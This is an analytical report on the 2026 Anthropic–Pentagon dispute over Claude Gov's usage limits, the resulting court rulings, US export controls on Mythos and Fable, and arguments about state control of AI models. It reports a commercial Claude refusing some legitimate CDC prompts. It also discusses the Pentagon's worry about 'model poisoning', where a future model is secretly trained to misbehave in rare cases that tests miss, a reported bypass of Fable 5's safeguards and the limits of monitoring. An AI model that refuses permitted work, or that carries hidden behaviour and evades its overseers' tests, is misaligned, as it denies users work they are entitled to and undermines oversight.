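Anthropic's usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with Claude. The companies that provided Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms had to accept a version of it. A limit that Anthropic wrote could therefore apply to the military through a contract between two private companies.

The version for military platforms was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, letting AI choose and attack human targets without a person making the decision).

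The Pentagon at first raised no security objection to these limits. After 18 months of vetting, its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In July 2025, the Pentagon's chief AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

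A supplier can do little to enforce a usage policy unless it can notice or stop a breach. The commercial version of Claude runs with software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot change what the model does. SpaceX could enforce its terms in Ukraine by cutting off the connection, but Anthropic had no similar way to cut off Claude Gov.

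### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth then issued a memorandum on January 9, 2026, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such language lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier cannot add limits of its own.

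Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. If so, a promise to obey the law gives little protection against them. He also argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This is a technical claim about Claude, and Anthropic might know more about it than the Pentagon does. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

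Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he wanted agreement by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the priority rating on the Pantex contract, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

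Lin pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The Defense Production Act would have been the more direct way to gain control, because it might have let the Pentagon obtain Claude on its own terms. Hegseth did not invoke the act, so neither court had to decide whether it allows this. Even a valid order might have worked better for a finished model than for the next one, which Anthropic's engineers would still have had to train.

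Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

NNSA quickly told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. But negotiations continued, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

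### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. On the basis of those statements, Lin treated the following facts as undisputed:

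- Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no further part in deploying it.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment.
- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users type.
- A deployed model is static. It does not change by itself, and a new version is a separate model that has to replace it entirely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.
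- Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems.

In this case, "undisputed" means that Anthropic offered evidence and the government offered none against it. A fact can be undisputed in court without any neutral expert having checked it. Both of Anthropic's witnesses worked for the company, which had a strong interest in appearing to have no control over its deployed models. Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered a hearing in July for the legal publication Lawfare. There was no trial at which lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses.

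The government's silence about any back door is still some evidence that there was none. It had engineers, access to the systems and a motive to find one. The Pentagon had also started an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any tampering. The government filed its whole administrative record publicly and did not argue that secrecy had weakened its case, so it is less likely to have withheld evidence to protect secrets.

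The order does not establish who has the weights of the deployed models. If they are on a cloud provider's machines, that company might be able to switch Claude off even though Anthropic cannot. The order also does not show whether the Pentagon can read, copy or retrain the weights, or whether someone else holds a decryption key. The evidence is therefore much stronger on the limits of Anthropic's control than on the extent of the Pentagon's.

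Michael cited two episodes as signs that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. In one, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He called this an "approval role" in the chain of decisions, while Lin treated it as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy.

Both descriptions fit the same arrangement. For those two uses, Anthropic claimed a contractual say over whether the military was allowed to use Claude, but it could not remotely prevent it. An officer who respected the contract would have had to wait for a private company's answer, which might be intolerable in a battle, but one who ignored it could have used the model anyway.

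In the other episode, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

### From a remote shutdown to a poisoned replacement

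The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he did not repeat this claim and instead discussed the risks of new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access "is not DoW's [the Department of War's] true concern". They called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's moral and political judgments, and the Pentagon might install it without knowing.

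Lin saw the change as evidence that the original explanation was a pretext. The change does cast doubt on the Pentagon's motives, but the worry about poisoning could be technically sound even if officials thought of it late. Poisoning is harder to rule out than a remote shutdown. Engineers can check whether a machine has a connection to Anthropic, but they cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A test shows only the behavior that its prompts trigger, so a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could pass.

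To protect itself, the Pentagon tested models on the kinds of tasks it intended to give them and decided when to install a new one. The government did not produce evidence that its tests would miss sabotage, though it would be hard to prove in advance what a test will miss. Lin also noted that many suppliers of defense software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that the difference was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

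A model can also fail a user without anyone intending sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody had reached into a running system to block the agency, because the restrictions came with the commercial model. A maker can therefore influence a delivered copy in several ways, and most of them do not need a connection to it:

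| What the maker might do | When it would act | What the California record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down or alter a running model | During an operation | Anthropic had no access, and the government offered no evidence that it did |
| Deliver a model that refuses some tasks | Before delivery | This happened to the CDC; the Pentagon tests each model before using it |
| Hide sabotage in a new version | Before delivery | The Pentagon controls testing and installation; nobody showed how much the tests would miss |
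| Decline to provide a new version | At any time between versions | A new Claude model has to come from Anthropic |

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to separate cases. Anthropic (2026) described the laws as different statutory authorities in a brief to the appeals court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
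| Origin | A defense law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Systems it protects | The military's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Source of the threat | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, on a direct petition |
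| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld it, 2–1 |

Anthropic could not bring all of its claims before Lin. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act gives a company 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review its exclusion.

Lin concluded that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found serious faults in the procedure. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.

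Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. The government won on the claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and on claims against some agencies that had not taken final action. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to choose another supplier.

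Thayer (2026), who had written a brief supporting the government in the other case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His objection does not depend on a remote switch, since military planners could reasonably worry that a company they rely on might impose new conditions on its next model.

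The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. Its order of April 8 left the exclusion in force while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced part of the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

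Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that, at the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and said the Pentagon would still be worried because the model is unpredictable. It also reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, reported that the panel's third member, Judge Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

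The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537, on September 25. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use presented a risk the 2018 act covers.

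Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A model whose training made it refuse a task could fail this way without anyone at Anthropic touching it, so the concern is compatible with the evidence in California that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The majority asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its judgment about a risk, and so did not have to find that Anthropic had planned or attempted sabotage. Courts usually give the government considerable latitude on such questions.

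The different statutes explain how one designation could fall while the other survived, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Anthropic made similar constitutional claims in both courts, over much the same events. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected that claim.

Critics of the September ruling have focused on its reading of the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, and that Congress's own words point to a different set of threats. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that had supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain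 risk.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. A rehearing could change the legal result but is unlikely to produce a technical inspection of Claude Gov.

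### One copy, the next version and the original

The California record indicates that once Claude Gov was running on a military system, Anthropic could not watch it, change it or turn it off. A state with this arrangement is much less exposed to a supplier interrupting an operation than Ukraine was with Starlink. Its position still depends on any cloud provider that runs the model, and on whatever refusals Anthropic trained into it before delivery.

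The Pentagon did not gain the same control over later versions. Less than six weeks after Trump's ban, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for cybersecurity. The company briefed officials at several agencies, and Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. News reports around that time said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Lin had suspended the government-wide ban in March, but the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose separate exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 act was still in force. These dealings show that the government soon wanted a model only Anthropic could supply.

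Hegseth's transition plan also suggests some dependence. He wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, although the company could not shut down the models already in place. The order does not specify what those services were. They might have included technical support or consisted only of permission to keep using the software while the Pentagon changed suppliers.

The government also had a great deal of power over Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the government exercised this power by shutting Anthropic out, which leaves the original weights, the training code and the engineers with the company. At Los Alamos, the government can replace the company that runs the laboratory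 and still keep the laboratory itself, the weapons data and most of the staff.

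## How governments control AI models that companies still hold

Los Alamos also keeps a copy of an AI model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia.

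Venado has no connection to the internet. Scientists at the three laboratories type their questions from desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it had moved the machine to a classified network for work that would include studying how plutonium ages. The move cut off some unclassified projects but let researchers use the model with secret weapons data. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

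As the laboratory's operator, Triad physically possesses this copy on the government's behalf. The government probably has custody too, since it controls who may use a classified system. The system has no outside connection, so OpenAI has no obvious way to watch the model or switch it off. But OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere and kept the original, so the laboratory cannot make the next version itself.

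OpenAI also kept some say over how the laboratories use the model. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security work, and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI did not say whether it could refuse a use that a laboratory wanted. Neither side published the license when announcing the arrangement, so outsiders do not know whether the laboratories may retrain the model. If they trained it on weapons data, the new weights might count as Restricted Data, which would give the government legal control over them whoever owned the original.

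The partnership has since grown. In December 2025, OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum on sharing information and planning further projects. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado but does not name them. Los Alamos is also due to get two more supercomputers for AI, Mission and Vision. Vox expected them in summer 2026, but the Energy Department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) puts full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

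With more chips, the laboratories will be able to run more copies of a model, but they will still need a developer to supply it. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that for the first time on such a scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

### The order on Mythos and Fable

The government has no such copy of most new models, but in 2026 it began to influence who else could use them. Anthropic had offered Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. When the company wanted to add more organizations, the White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

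On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the order was binding.

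Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so by the next day it had shut off both models for every customer. It could do this because customers reached the models through a service it controlled. The Commerce Department was relying on the company's power to switch off a commercial system, after the Pentagon had warned in its dispute with Anthropic over Claude that the company might switch off a military one.

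That method depends on how the developer distributes its models. It would not work on published weights, such as those of Mistral Large 4, or on an isolated copy like the one at Los Alamos. The order also left Anthropic with the original weights. Because it applied only to foreign nationals, the company's American engineers could still run both models.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. Bloomberg, which also saw it, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic later said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

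Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said another part of the department does such assessments. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

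### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two existing powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

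The department had never used these powers on an AI model in this way. Earlier rules concerned a model's weights or source code, whereas Lutnick's order appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled item. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that a foreigner's use of software over a network is not an export, as long as the foreigner receives no technology or source code.

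The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the department control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that lawmakers think the department lacks this power. The firm found that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person in the world.

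An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, which may leave the court little to decide.

He had already eased it on June 26, when he let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5. His June 30 letter removed the license requirement for both models, citing Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

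Anthropic therefore got its customers back in exchange for giving the government information and a continuing role in its releases. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers normally use that word for making a model behave as its developers intend, and it is unclear whether Lutnick meant that Anthropic had changed the model.

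### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the June 12 order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a gentler procedure. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

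A participating developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help officials choose those partners. Participation is formally voluntary, and Trump's order does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the next major release, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26, when it released the model in a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

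OpenAI decided to wait without being ordered to, but it did so two weeks after Anthropic had lost all access to its customers for the same kind of product. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he was asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

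The government may also have taken over the choice of early users. CNBC reported in July that a new program, Gold Eagle, would decide which organizations receive new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government must now approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program, Daybreak. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. Quartz (2026) gives a similar account but relies on the same CNBC report, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

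In early August the White House went over its finished AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, and only selected companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. The center, a liberal advocacy group, fears that a president could use secret decisions about access to reward friends and punish enemies, for example by letting only one political party have a new model before an election. But it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

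"De facto licensing" describes the events of June well, since two companies held back products until officials agreed. The term fits later releases less clearly. A company that waits for permission has accepted a government veto, but it may only be sharing information if it gives the government 30 days of early access and then launches on its own schedule. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies because they cannot read the document that determines it.

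In its response to the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* The White House added deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to hire their auditors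 before they know the standards.

An audit gives the state information at most, and only if someone shares the results. Even then, the state may be slow to act, as it was after GAO warned about F-35 data rights. The AI companies will also hire their own auditors.

### The request about cryptography

All these measures concern what a company gives to other people. In early December 2026, however, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their own research on cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communications. According to a summary on the news site Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it.

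The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

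If the report is right, the NSA asked for a veto over how developers use their own models on their own machines. The companies' statement does not suggest that they accepted all of this request. The June order on Mythos gave the government no such power, because an American engineer could have used the model to look for weaknesses in codes without exporting anything. By contrast, a weapons contractor's discovery about bomb design would automatically be Restricted Data.

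The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that even a complete pause at two companies might not keep such knowledge secret for long. She favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### China's draft export controls

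On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

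Lutnick's order had covered the kind of remote use that China's draft does not restrict. The Chinese rule makes more sense if the main worry is losing the model, and the American approach makes more sense if the worry is what a foreigner could do with the model's answers, such as break into a network.

The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. These provisions reflect the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

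Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. For now, this gives the state information about the exports. If the state adopts the draft, it will also be able to block exports of restricted models, but companies will still possess the models and can use them in China.

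### Control without custody

| Measure | Status | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model on Venado | Agreement with OpenAI | Possession and probable custody of one copy |
| Order on Mythos and Fable | Binding; withdrawn after 18 days | A veto over release to foreigners and their remote use |
| Anthropic's June commitments | Conditions for lifting the order | Information and influence over later releases |
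| Framework for new models | Officially voluntary; unpublished | Early access, information and a say in choosing partners |
| Gold Eagle | Press report; officially voluntary | A veto over early users, if the report is right |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Information, if it receives the audits |
| Cryptography request | Press report of a request | Information; a veto over use only if the companies accept it |
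| China's draft controls | Draft, with registration already required | Information now; a veto over overseas deployment later |

Apart from Venado, the state acts through a company that still has the weights. This can be effective when the company obeys. With the June order, the government stopped public access to two models within a day, far faster than it could replace the operator of Los Alamos. It did not need to seize a data center, hire engineers or know how to run the models. Anthropic had strong reasons to comply with American law because of its customers, staff and revenue.

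The speed also harmed people the government had no reason to restrict. Anthropic cut off its American customers too, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to Baran. A state with custody of the model could have chosen who kept access, if it had staff who could run the service.

A veto over release also barely restricts the developer's own use of a model. The veto is powerful against a company that makes money by selling access, but an export license would do little to stop one that wanted to use its best model secretly. Officials can learn what a model can do through early access, but they won't learn everything the developer is doing with it.

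Secrecy makes it hard to judge how far the American system goes. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished by October 13, and that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. The government may have good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, but those reasons don't explain why it also keeps the companies' duties secret.

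The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies of Lutnick's letter. The Commerce Department sends such letters privately to individual companies, so another developer could receive one and comply without its customers knowing why it never released a model.

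## Arguments over whether an AI model can be divided the same way

Within days of the Pentagon's move to cut off Anthropic in late February 2026, commentators were arguing over whether a private company should set terms for the armed forces. Many compared AI to nuclear weapons. Some used the comparison to argue that a company with a powerful model already has a weapon, and others to argue that elected officials must decide how the military uses one. The first claim is about possession and the ability to use a weapon, and the second is about authority, so a good argument for one may not support the other.

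### A private power base

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes the case for the state in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He thinks international law counts for little because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. In his view, nuclear weapons give a state that kind of power, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. He concludes that unless Anthropic leaves decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

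Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the US military, so his argument is a prediction about what a state would do if models came close to rivaling it. He mainly charges Anthropic with being naive about state power, which the podcast host Robert Wiblin distinguishes from the charge that it was undemocratic. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, accused Anthropic of being undemocratic when he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey, but says his own argument does not depend on a belief in democracy.

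Readers disagreed about what he was defending. Gruber (2026) took the essay as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber also noted that Congress had played no part in the affair.

The company in Thompson's example has nuclear weapons and also dictates terms, but his first option deals only with the terms. If Anthropic left every decision about military use to the president, it would still have its weights and could change its mind later. Someone who thought the weights were the danger would want the government to take them away, but Thompson, whose argument is about authority, does not ask for that.

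The investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in how governments treat AI companies, offers a thought experiment about possession. A company called McBombalds keeps its own nuclear arsenal, can disable the kill switch, and assures everyone that its executives are trustworthy. McBombalds would be alarming even if it never placed conditions on its customers. But the analogy depends on a model being able to do what a bomb does with little else, which is the point in dispute.

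### Smith's monopoly on force

The economics writer Noah Smith comes closer to saying that whoever has the weights has the weapon. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a state cannot function without a monopoly on the use of force. The owner of a single nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop that person from destroying a city. Since people in the industry expect the best models to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, Smith concludes that a company demanding full control of one is asking for the right to possess nuclear weapons. If a company had sole control of an obedient superintelligence, he writes, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". (Smith says Amodei is a personal friend.)

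Smith's conclusion follows only if a model can overpower a government by itself, without the state's missiles or targeting data. The argument is therefore strongest for a future system, and for present systems it has to be checked separately for each use.

He also worries about ordinary users, such as an angry teenager who might get around an AI agent's safeguards and have it arrange for a laboratory to make a deadly virus. The example builds on Amodei's warning that AI could give destructive skills to people who now lack them. Amodei's wider fear, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that nobody knows whether human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

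Smith's example shows that AI can be dangerous in private hands, but the teenager in it never has the weights. He uses a model that a company runs, so a law against private possession would not stop him if the company, or a state agency in its place, kept selling access. Checks on customers and on laboratories might stop him.

Smith considers cars as a counterexample. A driver can kill a crowd, yet governments let the public own cars because restricting them as tightly as guns would devastate the economy. But he suspects that governments have left AI agents alone mainly because nobody has yet used one in a terrible attack.

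### Ball's defense of contract terms

Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected more to the punishment than to the complaint. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he points out that military contracts routinely restrict use. A telecommunications company may bar its system from certain countries, and an aircraft maker may certify a jet only for certain conditions. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons partly resembles the aircraft maker's, because Anthropic judged its product not good enough for the job.

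Ball accepts that Anthropic's terms felt more like policy than engineering, and thinks the military probably should not agree to such terms. But two administrations had agreed to them. No law allows technical limits while forbidding policy limits, partly because legislators would struggle to define the difference. He thinks the Pentagon should have canceled the contract and written a procurement rule to keep such terms out of classified work, including subcontractors' work. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) likewise listed terminating the contract or holding a new competition as options.

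His main concern is private property. He imagines the military asking Google to sell it every individual's search data and threatening to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. Google would be paid, but it could not set terms or refuse the sale. He also warns against equating government control with democratic control.

In a March interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Ball called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "quite poor". Even so, he thought the government had a fair point about a company that sells it a warhead and then withholds the weapon because the company disapproves of the war. He also criticized Anthropic, saying that if its limits mattered so much, it should have refused to sell to the military in 2024 until Congress wrote them into law.

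These arguments concern who may set the terms of a sale. A company's right to refuse a customer does not settle whether it may keep what it refused to sell. On that question, Ball helps the other side by conceding that nobody needs a military arsenal to use these models for harm, because anyone can launch a cyberattack.

According to Ball, OpenAI's rival agreement with the Pentagon relied on technical safeguards instead of the contractual limits that Anthropic wanted. If OpenAI controlled how the military's system was deployed, the model could refuse a request that it classified as domestic mass surveillance. A company could therefore accept "all lawful uses" in its contract and still have more practical power to block a use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

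### A technology with many uses

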